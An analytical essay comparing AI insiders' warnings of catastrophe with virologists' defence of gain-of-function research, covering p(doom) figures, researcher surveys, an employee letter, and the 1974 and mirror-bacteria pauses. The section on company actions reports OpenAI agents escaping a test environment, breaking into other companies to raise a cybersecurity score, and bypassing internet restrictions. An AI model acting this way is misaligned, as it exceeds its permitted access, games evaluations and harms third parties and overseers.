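People in the field call their estimates "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, and lists of these numbers circulate widely. One in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) runs from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Such lists are easy to misread because people mean different things by doom. Amodei's usual figure of 10% to 25%, for example, is the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He includes harm that people, organisations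 and states do with AI, so a terrible war that left most of humanity alive might count.

More insiders gave figures in video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published after Coxon's resignation. They included Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

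| Who | Stated chance | Time span | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Next decade | AI kills all humans | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | A decade | AI kills all humans | International Business Times |
| Geoffrey Irving | About half | Not given | Extinction | SMARTmania |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Not given | Extinction | SMARTmania |
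| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% | Not given | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Not given | Not clearly defined | Axios |
| Paul Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | Very near term | Permanent loss of control | Chivers |
| Samuel Marks | "Could happen" | Next few years | Extinction or similarly bad | Axios |
| Jacob Coxon | "Could" | By 2030 | AI kills everyone | Axios |

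Hubinger's claim is much stronger than Amodei's, despite the similar percentages, because Hubinger means that every human will die within ten years. None of the numbers comes from a calculation anyone could repeat. Hinton told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "really just making a wild guess", Axios reported. In this respect the AI warnings are weaker than the critics' case against the ferret experiments, because Inglesby and Lipsitch could start from actual infection rates and laboratory accidents.

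### The employees' letter

Many more insiders signed a letter with a milder request. On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They began by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but this was not guaranteed, and that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research.

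The open letter had 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom withheld their names, when akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The total later rose to about 1,400. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within a day or so (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

The letter shows that concern about the speed of AI development extends well beyond a few famous people, but it is much weaker evidence that insiders fear extinction. An employee could sign it as a precaution while expecting things to go well and wanting no slowdown now. Signing also took less courage once the employers had agreed, although nearly a quarter of the early signatories still chose to stay anonymous. Many employees of the companies did not sign, and their reasons could range from disagreement to never having read the letter.

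Some staff went further in September. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" because AI systems would probably drive more and more of their own development in the next few years.

### What surveys of AI researchers found

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has surveyed the wider field four times since 2016. It published the latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. The group emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake,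 according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report.

In the most quoted question, researchers were asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, and the mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some people gave very large numbers. Hanania observed in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, and he concluded that the field can't agree on anything. That fairly describes the estimates, but people who answered 2% and 20% could still agree that the danger deserves serious work, and 72% of the respondents wanted more research on AI safety.

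*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when 1,321 people answered the same question in 2023, their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The median therefore doubled to 10% in a year, while the mean hardly changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion could be enough to explain the doubling.

The question also covers permanent disempowerment, which leaves people alive, and sets no deadline. Adding a deadline changes the answers somewhat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports a mean of 14.4% for the next 100 years in 2023. In the latest edition of its survey, AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question and got a mean of 18.2%, almost the same as for the general version alone.

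The answers to a different pair of questions give more reason for caution. On average, the researchers thought there was an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 edition. But when AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. If a question's wording can shift the researchers' forecasts by half a century, they probably don't have a settled probability of extinction either.

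Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions, because many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics refused for the same reason, the results overstate the field's concern. Replying to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. The sample may also understate that concern. Frontier companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list, so their employees are probably underrepresented, and Marks says senior people there are the most worried.

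Researchers mention extinction much less often when they can name their own worries. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, took this as a sign that the field is not very concerned about extinction. But a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still mention disinformation first, because it is already happening. Similarly, when the AI Impacts respondents rated dangers over the next thirty years, 83% thought AI that spreads false information, such as faked videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

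Results from other polls depend heavily on who is asked and what counts as a catastrophe. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members answered a version of the AI Impacts question, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. Most of the difference probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025 and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if things went on as usual. The threshold for a catastrophe was about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack could qualify through financial losses alone.

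Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 AI researchers at the start of October 2026, after Coxon's resignation. More than four in ten gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* Nearly half expected AI's overall effect on humanity to be positive. The sample is small, but the results do not suggest that ordinary researchers suddenly panicked.

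Not all researchers who see a danger want to slow down. When asked in December 2024 which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. In the Cybernews poll, nearly 40% wanted to slow work on the most powerful models and another 16% wanted a temporary halt. Opinion may well have shifted after the events of the summer, though the two polls had different respondents and questions.

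### Prominent figures and typical researchers

The famous warnings may not reflect the median researcher's view, even though Hinton and the median survey respondent both gave 10%. Hinton was estimating the chance that everyone dies within ten years, while the survey figure covered a broader set of outcomes with no time limit. The typical researcher might put the chance of extinction by 2036 far lower.

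Part of the gap comes from who speaks in public. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. People with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety teams were overrepresented. Researchers who work on something else, such as making chips run faster, and rarely think about extinction have little reason to give an interview about it. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

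Insiders also disagree about how fast AI will improve. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities in the summer of 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. The disagreement matters for the extinction warnings because someone who expects decades of gradual progress also expects time to fix problems. The interviewees worried most often about the concentration of power and rapid progress in secret, which could do enormous harm without killing everybody.

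Academics also have a professional habit of avoiding predictions. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher describes a meeting in October 2026 at which university scientists in his working group were averse to speculating about future systems. He traces this to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a poor reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much. He thinks this caution has become less useful, because his colleagues can hardly name a task they are sure AI won't manage soon. Some of them tell him that AI will overtake people at every cognitive task before long, "but otherwise seem to live their lives as before". Such a person would appear alarmed or relaxed in a survey depending on the questions.

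So company staff and academics may have different information, different habits, or both. Early access to new models could make employees at frontier companies better judges. But they also chose to work on the most powerful systems they could find, and even before seeing one, they may have expected such systems to change the world.

### Insiders who reject the alarm

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is as eminent as Hinton and Bengio but reaches the opposite conclusion. He agrees that any probability of an AI catastrophe is a wild guess, but considers one "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate as below 0.01%. He has called large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If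 he is right about that, the companies' forecasts of superintelligence within a few years are badly wrong.

Many researchers accept part of this argument. In the Cybernews poll, more than half said AI would need a technical breakthrough to match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and about 70% said the same of superintelligence. But the argument is mainly about timing. Somebody may find the breakthrough, perhaps with the help of existing systems, and the question of control would then return. LeCun now runs his own company, AMI Labs, so like Altman and Amodei he has a commercial interest in this dispute.

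Gary Marcus, another prominent critic of language models, takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans. Hinton answers that a superintelligent system would have so many ways to do it that the details don't matter. It could, for example, design new viruses or get into nuclear command systems. He compares people to a class of three-year-olds nominally in charge of an adult.

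Hinton's comparison is reasonable if a system is that much cleverer than people, has aims of its own and faces few limits on what it can reach. Marcus doubts those assumptions. Killing every human being, including those in remote places, would also be very hard, and a list of weapons does not show how a system would do it. On the other hand, the plans that three-year-olds can foresee are a poor guide to what an adult might do. Neither man can settle this with present systems, and Marcus's objection applies much less to an outcome such as Christiano's, in which people lose control and most of them may die.

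Others accept that extinction is possible but think the subject takes attention from existing harms. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington pointed in 2023 to biased models and a lack of transparency. He compared the focus on extinction to building fallout shelters while people go hungry. This argument about priorities would be weaker if the risk within a decade were 10%.

Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta builds frontier AI, suggested in September 2026 that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His position resembles that of the virologists who wanted decisions about risky work left to the people who do it.

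### What the companies have done

An incident in July 2026 gave the companies a reason to act on their warnings. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Hinton later compared the episode to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and said the equivalent of Chernobyl was still to come.

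The pause lasted two weeks and covered only the training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic also halted some evaluations over the summer while they added monitoring and safeguards. In early September OpenAI released Astra, its most capable model so far.

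OpenAI went further later that month. After an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. These steps delayed a company in a close race, but they were responses to particular failures, and OpenAI has presented them as a way to add safeguards before resuming. It has not said it will stop building more powerful systems.

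In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it now promises to stop only if it has a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The old pledge was most valuable when rivals were likely to catch up, because stopping would then be expensive, though a company in that position may see little point in stopping alone. Anthropic's warnings have not become any milder since it dropped the pledge.

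Amodei and Altman both want the industry to slow down together. Irving thinks they exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and says the companies could stop unilaterally. Hinton was glad that Anthropic at least warns people, but he was not convinced that it should press on in case China gets there first. In September, Axios described the companies as going "full speed ahead" even as they asked for regulation or a global pause. By the end of the month that was a little too strong for OpenAI, though neither it nor Anthropic had given up the race.

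The flu researchers, by contrast, voluntarily paused the experiments for a year, although they defended the work throughout. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI companies, because the virologists gave up only one kind of experiment on one virus and had no investors expecting a product. Both leading laboratories also joined the pause, so neither could overtake the other. Still, the virologists stopped for much longer than OpenAI did in August after its agents attacked other companies.

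The contrast between what AI insiders and virologists say is best supported for those closest to the riskiest work. Kawaoka and Fouchier defended their experiments, while Amodei, Altman and several of their senior researchers warn that their own industry could cause a catastrophe. The contrast is less certain for the wider fields, because AI researchers have answered an anonymous question about extinction, but the 2024 survey that included virologists had no question about whether the ferret experiments were worth the risk.

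AI insiders and virologists differ much less in whether they continue their work, and some of their reasons for continuing are similar. Nanda puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he calls absurdly high. He says he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Kawaoka likewise thought his experiments would protect people, which is why he wanted to resume them.

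## Why did insiders in the two fields take opposite public positions?

Virologists and AI executives differ in who pays them, what they could lose by admitting a danger, and what kind of danger their work poses. With only two fields to compare, almost any of these differences could explain why one group defends its work and the other warns about it. A few cases that break the pattern help narrow the possibilities. Molecular biologists called for a pause in their own research in 1974, scientists who had hoped to build mirror-image bacteria helped call for a halt to that work in 2024, and some AI leaders see little cause for alarm.

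### Who can stop the work

NIH has historically been the main funder of risky pathogen research in the United States, so a virologist who calls an experiment too dangerous gives NIH a reason to end it. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, and no American federal law requires them to ask permission before training a frontier model, so their executives can warn of catastrophe and keep training. If this explains the contrast, virologists should be most defensive when their grants are at risk, and AI executives should become more guarded once a government can stop them.

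The 2014 funding pause gave virologists good reason to worry. Undark reported that Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois had a grant on hold for a few months, although he describes his flu strain as low-risk. Seema Lakdawala, then a postdoctoral researcher at NIH, spent about a month that summer checking hundreds of thousands of frozen flu samples with her colleagues. She cut back on work with dangerous pathogens when she opened her own laboratory in Pittsburgh in 2015.

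Two years later she received some weakened bird flu viruses. The university's safety officers insisted that the viruses fell under special security rules and brought the police to confiscate them. Then the FBI called, and she hired a lawyer. She says the university eventually accepted that the viruses weren't dangerous, while the university says it followed the proper procedures. "I'm not putting myself out there," she said. Someone with that experience is unlikely to tell officials to worry more about flu research.

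Public funding also affects how virologists argue for their work. The New Atlantis points out that governments support this research mainly because they expect it to help public health and national security, so a virologist who questions those benefits weakens the case for funding it. Some virologists privately told the magazine that journals add to the pressure, because prestigious ones may prefer experiments on real biological material to computer simulations, and riskier work is easier to publish.

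But the timing is a problem for this explanation, because Kawaoka was already defending transmission studies in January 2012, more than two years before the funding pause. He may have expected trouble, as the organisers of the flu researchers' own moratorium did. The review process that replaced the pause in 2017 was also fairly mild at first. Two earlier projects resumed, and the reviewers approved a third with changes, although its money eventually went to alternative approaches. Dependence on NIH probably made virologists more defensive, but these accounts mostly describe how restrictions affected their work, without showing that money changed what anyone said about the ferret experiments.

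### What an admission implies

A customer who hears that an AI system could kill everyone might conclude that it is capable enough to write good software too. Virologists don't gain customers by warning that a flu virus could kill many people. A virologist who agrees that a laboratory virus could cause a pandemic accepts some responsibility if one ever does, and may invite suspicion that research caused the last pandemic.

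This explanation doesn't require anyone to lie, because people are more likely to keep saying things that do them little harm. An executive who sincerely fears AI may be able to say so with little harm to the business, while a virologist who voices sincere doubts may do a lot of harm to the laboratory.

The suspicion had practical consequences after Covid-19. In May 2024 the Biden administration suspended the NIH grants of EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had used federal money to fund coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Democrats in Congress stressed that they had found no evidence that this research started the pandemic, but joined Republicans in questioning the group's failure to meet reporting requirements. Goodrum, who helped write the 2023 commentary, was unsettled to see scientists "accused of criminal intent".

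Laura Kahn, who has written a book on Covid-19 and advises Biosafety Now, complained that virologists would not ask whether their own work could have caused such a calamity. They could be reluctant because an admission would harm them, or because they believe, as Goodrum does, that the virus came from animals.

In August 2020 Imperiale and Casadevall, who supported the research, conceded that their opponents' central argument had "proved correct in the sense that the world was unprepared for COVID-19". They acknowledged how much harm an escaped virus could do, but did not concede that one had escaped.

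Danger can also make a virology result sound impressive. In 2011, when his result was new, Fouchier called his virus one of the most dangerous anyone could make. He had less reason to emphasize the danger once a government board was deciding whether the public should see his methods.

Warnings about AI grew louder in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies. If blame makes people go quiet, the warnings should have faded. But the break-ins killed nobody, so they were a mild test of that idea. If an AI accident killed people, AI executives might sound much more like virologists.

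### Who enters the field

Several founders of AI companies were worried about AI before they had products to sell. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer the following year that AI was his number one risk for this century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Ten months later he, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that was supposed to make AI benefit everyone. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, with safety as its declared purpose.

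The founders usually justify building a technology they consider dangerous by arguing that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it had better be people who take the danger seriously. That argument attracts employees who share the worry, so the share of alarmed people is probably higher at frontier companies than among programmers in general.

Most virologists enter their field to understand or fight disease, and they tend to see nature as the main threat. In the 2024 expert survey, nearly all of them expected the next pandemic to have a natural origin. To someone who thinks this way, an experiment that identifies dangerous wild viruses looks like protection.

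The timing supports this explanation, because Legg and Altman gave their warnings before they had products to advertise, though they could still have benefited from sounding important to investors and recruits. The explanation also fits the difference between Zuckerberg and Amodei. Zuckerberg, who built a social network and came to frontier AI later, is much less alarmed.

This explanation fits Hinton and Bengio less well. Both spent decades developing neural networks before they began warning the public about extinction in 2023, so whatever changed their minds was not their reason for choosing the field.

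### Who can afford to leave

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He added that Google had acted very responsibly. He didn't need a laboratory for people to keep listening to him. Younger AI researchers also have options. Christiano, for example, left OpenAI and still got a seat on its board later.

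A virologist who studies dangerous pathogens needs a high-containment laboratory, permits, trained staff and grants, and would lose most of these by resigning. Colleagues who might resent public criticism also review the virologist's papers and grant applications. Dissent in virology should therefore come mostly from retired people and neighbouring fields, and to a large extent it does. Wain-Hobson is an emeritus professor, and the careers of Lipsitch and Ebright do not depend on making flu viruses spread between ferrets.

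Junior scientists are in the weakest position. Anice Lowen told Undark that trainees can be two or three years into a project when politics or bad press changes how officials enforce the rules. They may then be unable to publish their results, or may face personal attacks if they do. Such a trainee has little to gain from arguing publicly for either side.

The difficulty of leaving explains why virologists might have stayed silent better than it explains why they defended the research. A virologist who feared for her career could have kept quiet in 2014, but hundreds of people signed the Scientists for Science statement. Leaving Google made it easier for Hinton to speak, but leaving can't be the main reason AI insiders give warnings. Hubinger and Marks gave theirs while still working at Anthropic, and Amodei and Altman run the companies they are warning about.

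### A virus in the freezer and a system nobody has built

Anyone who agreed that Fouchier's virus was too dangerous to make was also criticising the laboratory that held it and the officials who had approved the work. An AI researcher can say that a future system might kill everyone without admitting that today's product is unsafe or that a colleague made a mistake. If this difference matters, scientists in any field should find it easier to warn about things nobody has built yet.

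Even a danger that lies in the future does not persuade every scientist to withhold results. In 1939, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing new results on nuclear fission, according to Aidinoff and Kaiser in *We've Been Here Before*. Some of them refused.

Experience may make virologists more willing to defend risky research. They have handled dangerous viruses for decades, and they would often be the first victims of an accident, so they have a strong motive to be careful. Years of safe work can make people confident, sometimes with good reason. But a handful of laboratories could easily go decades without an accident that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year. If such an accident could kill millions, their clean record would be weak evidence that the risk was acceptable. AI researchers have no comparable record with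 superintelligence, so they have less to reassure them.

AI insiders have kept warning of catastrophe even as the danger has become less hypothetical. After the break-ins of July 2026, they could point to existing systems that had escaped their limits. Most still thought any catastrophe was some years away, so even then they did not have to say that their current work could kill everyone.

### Who speaks for the field

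A learned society such as ASM has reason to defend its members' work and little reason to criticise a few of them on behalf of everyone else. ASM opposed the 2024 Senate bill on risky research, and its director of federal affairs, Amalia Corby, asked what the bill would add when agencies were already carrying out a new White House policy.

Other learned societies have defended more obviously harmful work. After the First World War, American chemists argued that poison gas was a relatively humane weapon because it supposedly reduced total casualties. The American Chemical Society successfully lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, which banned chemical weapons.

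No single body plays this role in AI. Companies compete, and researchers have often expressed their worries through open letters and conferences. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) describes how the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, brought AI researchers to Asilomar, California, in 2017 to agree on 23 principles. In 2020 a leading AI conference began asking authors to discuss the ethical and social consequences of their papers. A worried minority can become visible in this way without first persuading the leaders of a professional association.

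These arrangements probably affect how united each field sounds. They explain less about what individuals think, because Kawaoka and Fouchier defended their experiments in their own names, and Scientists for Science was a website, not a learned society. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) can also tolerate warnings about microbiology. *Mirror Bacteria*, an article on its website, reported scientists' 2024 warning about mirror-image bacteria and their conclusion that nobody should make them. Vaughn Cooper, ASM's president-elect, was one of those scientists.

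### Both groups may be right

The simplest explanation is that the hazards differ. A handful of laboratories work on enhanced viruses inside several layers of containment, and even a terrible flu pandemic would leave most people alive. A superintelligent AI, if anyone built one, might resist containment. Virologists could then be right that their research is worth the risk, while AI insiders are right that theirs could kill everyone.

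Well-informed people with nothing at stake don't reliably agree with the insiders in each field, though they mostly should if the hazards alone explain the contrast. Lipsitch and Relman, who know a great deal about infectious disease, thought the virologists were too relaxed, and many AI researchers give far lower risk estimates than Hubinger.

Values also complicate the explanation. In 2014, Casadevall, Imperiale and the philosopher Don Howard argued that scientific knowledge should count as a benefit of gain-of-function experiments even though it is almost impossible to quantify. With knowledge included, they thought the benefits were "potentially so great as to warrant our risking more than we otherwise might", as quoted in The New Atlantis. Someone could accept all their facts about viruses and still refuse to take that extra risk for the sake of knowledge.

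A virologist may defend an experiment because it is safe and also be glad that defending it protects a grant. We cannot tell from motives whether the experiment is safe, so the cases in which biologists did raise the alarm are more informative.

### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists in California learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result. Laboratories everywhere now use this technique, called recombinant DNA, for instance to make insulin. Some of the researchers worried that the bacteria might also acquire, for example, resistance to antibiotics or genes that cause cancer. After a conference in 1973, they wrote to the US national academies of science and medicine to warn of a potential hazard, while acknowledging that nobody had established one.

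The following spring Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, met a small group of colleagues in David Baltimore's office at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Baltimore recalled that even simple scenarios on paper frightened them enough that, for some experiments, "we didn’t want to see them done at all". The group published a letter in three leading journals asking scientists everywhere to put off certain kinds of experiment until they had dealt with the risks. Berg admitted that this could mean abandoning some worthwhile research. Sundaram writes that, as far as anyone can tell, researchers complied.

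In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar to decide what should happen next. A few lawyers, some journalists and one bioethicist also attended. They recommended matching containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and continuing to postpone the most worrying ones. NIH drew heavily on their advice for its June 1976 guidelines.

The Asilomar meeting was less orderly than its reputation as a model of responsible science suggests. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes (2026, *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*) that Nobel laureates argued on both sides and that participants did not start to set out guidelines until the lawyers mentioned liability. The agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy, and some critics have asked whether the scientists were mainly trying to prevent stricter rules from outside.

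If that was the aim, it only partly succeeded. On the evening that NIH's guidelines came out, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether to allow the experiments at Harvard and MIT. A citizens' board then met twice a week through the autumn and demanded extra safeguards, including regular inspections. The city made the safeguards law in February 1977. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

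This case counts against several of the explanations. The scientists worked at universities, many with public grants, and none of them had to leave a job to speak. The National Academy of Sciences, a pillar of the American scientific establishment, helped them by asking Berg's group to organise the meeting. The scientists were also the same type of people as virologists. Baltimore studied viruses that cause tumours, work that won him a Nobel Prize later in 1975. Berg worked with a monkey virus, and had already put off plans to insert its DNA into bacteria.

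But the circumstances were different from those of 2012. Nobody had yet done the most worrying experiments, so no one had to defend an existing virus or explain an accident. The scientists who called for the pause expected it to be temporary and helped write the rules for ending it. They gave up time and perhaps some discoveries, but they did not ask anyone to close a field.

### Mirror-image bacteria

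The molecules of life have a handedness. DNA twists to the right in every known organism, and the building blocks of proteins are left-handed. Each molecule in a mirror bacterium would be the mirror image of the normal one. Nobody can make such a bacterium yet.

A mirror bacterium might be very hard to stop if it escaped. Immune systems rely on receptors that fit molecules of a particular shape, as a glove fits one hand, so they might fail to detect it. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and it could still grow because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024), 38 scientists warned that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across many ecosystems. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they were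 safe.

Some of the authors had wanted to create mirror bacteria. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," said John Glass, who builds synthetic cells. The foundation then awarded a grant to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". The grant was worth three million dollars, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, and Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the recipients.

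Other people raised the alarm first. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, had been studying catastrophic biological risks, and in 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity work at MIT. Esvelt became worried about mirror life, and in February 2022 he described his concerns to Relman over dinner, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, but none of them could reassure him. By late 2023 a larger group, including Adamala, was trying to disprove the idea that mirror cells would be an existential threat.

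Most of the eventual authors had been sceptical at first. Glass realised that his last 20 years of work could help make a catastrophe possible, and said, "the more this went on, the more I started feeling ill". Adamala was embarrassed that she had not raised the risks herself. Glass pointed out that the 2019 meeting had included no immunologists or infectious disease specialists. The builders had missed the danger partly because it lay outside their expertise, which none of the explanations about incentives would predict.

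Adamala and colleagues wanted funders to refuse to support any research that aims to create mirror bacteria. Virologists have resisted this kind of funding decision, but here the proposal came from people who had held a grant for such research. Dependence on public money therefore doesn't always make scientists defend a line of research.

They were not giving up much, however. They expected mirror bacteria to be at least a decade away and thought the benefits would be limited. Biologists once hoped to use mirror cells as drug factories, but chemists have since learned to make mirror molecules without them, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). Adamala, Glass and their co-authors asked for no new restrictions on most of that chemistry and wanted most research on ordinary synthetic cells to continue, so the two gave up their ambition to make mirror cells but kept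 their laboratories.

Scientists with more current work at stake have been less enthusiastic. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, and he thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) called for an effort to bridge the opposing views. He wants to develop mirror versions of ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells, because they might produce useful drugs more efficiently. Adamala would rule out mirror ribosomes because she thinks a mirror cell would be fairly easy to make once they exist.

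Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* reported that Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, also warned against restricting research too early. Zhu and Klussmann may be protecting their work, but they may also know better than most people how much the field has left to do.

Money could also have influenced the scientists who raised the alarm. Coefficient Giving helps fund the nonprofit that now organises discussion of mirror life, and its staff helped persuade Glass. A researcher who wants support from a funder worried about catastrophic risks has a reason to find such risks. But the scientists also published a 299-page technical report, so critics can examine their argument.

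Some researchers doubt that argument. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin places mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he thinks the subject deserves more study. Others note that the immune system already recognises certain sugars in both left- and right-handed forms. Nobody can test the worst case directly without making the organism.

### AI leaders who are not alarmed

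Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction, but LeCun does not, even though the three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. LeCun also worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher. For about a decade, Hinton was at Google and LeCun was at Meta, while Bengio stayed mainly at a university.

Explanations based on money and blame do not account for this split among AI insiders. Meta had plenty of private capital, faced the same weak rules as Google, and could have made its systems sound powerful by calling them dangerous. LeCun was also talking about future systems, and had no learned society pressing him to conform. If these conditions were enough to produce warnings, he should have warned of catastrophe too.

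Meta's incentives differed somewhat, though. For several years it released its most capable models for anyone to download and modify, and a government that believed in an extinction risk might well have banned that. LeCun also has technical reasons for his view. His case shows that people with similar training and comparable jobs can reach opposite conclusions, but it is hard to tell whether Meta's strategy influenced his judgement or simply suited it.

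### Which explanations survive

Dependence on public funders cannot explain the contrast by itself, because the biologists who warned about research in their own field in 1974 and 2024 depended on them too. A narrower and more plausible explanation is that scientists resist restrictions that would end work they are already doing. That fits the virologists who defended their research after 2014 and Zhu's objections to halting work before mirror ribosomes are made. It also fits the AI executives who warn about future systems while they continue to build present ones.

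The idea that it is easier to warn about something nobody has built fits nearly as many cases. It is not a sufficient explanation, because chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out the danger of mirror life in the 1990s, yet the biologists who met in 2019 still saw only an exciting project. More importantly, the recombinant DNA and mirror-life cases give no way to distinguish this explanation from the one about current work. In both, the danger lay in the future and the people who warned of it had little existing research to lose, whereas the ferret experiments differed on both counts.

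Fear of blame is also hard to separate from these two, because a scientist whose virus already exists has a project to protect and would have to answer for any accident. But it can't explain everything, since virologists were defending their work long before Covid-19.

Of these accounts, only founding motives explain why Anthropic sounds so different from Meta, but they don't explain Hinton's change of mind or the alarm among biologists in 1974. The freedom to leave and the lack of a single professional body probably make dissent in AI louder and easier to find, but both are secondary.

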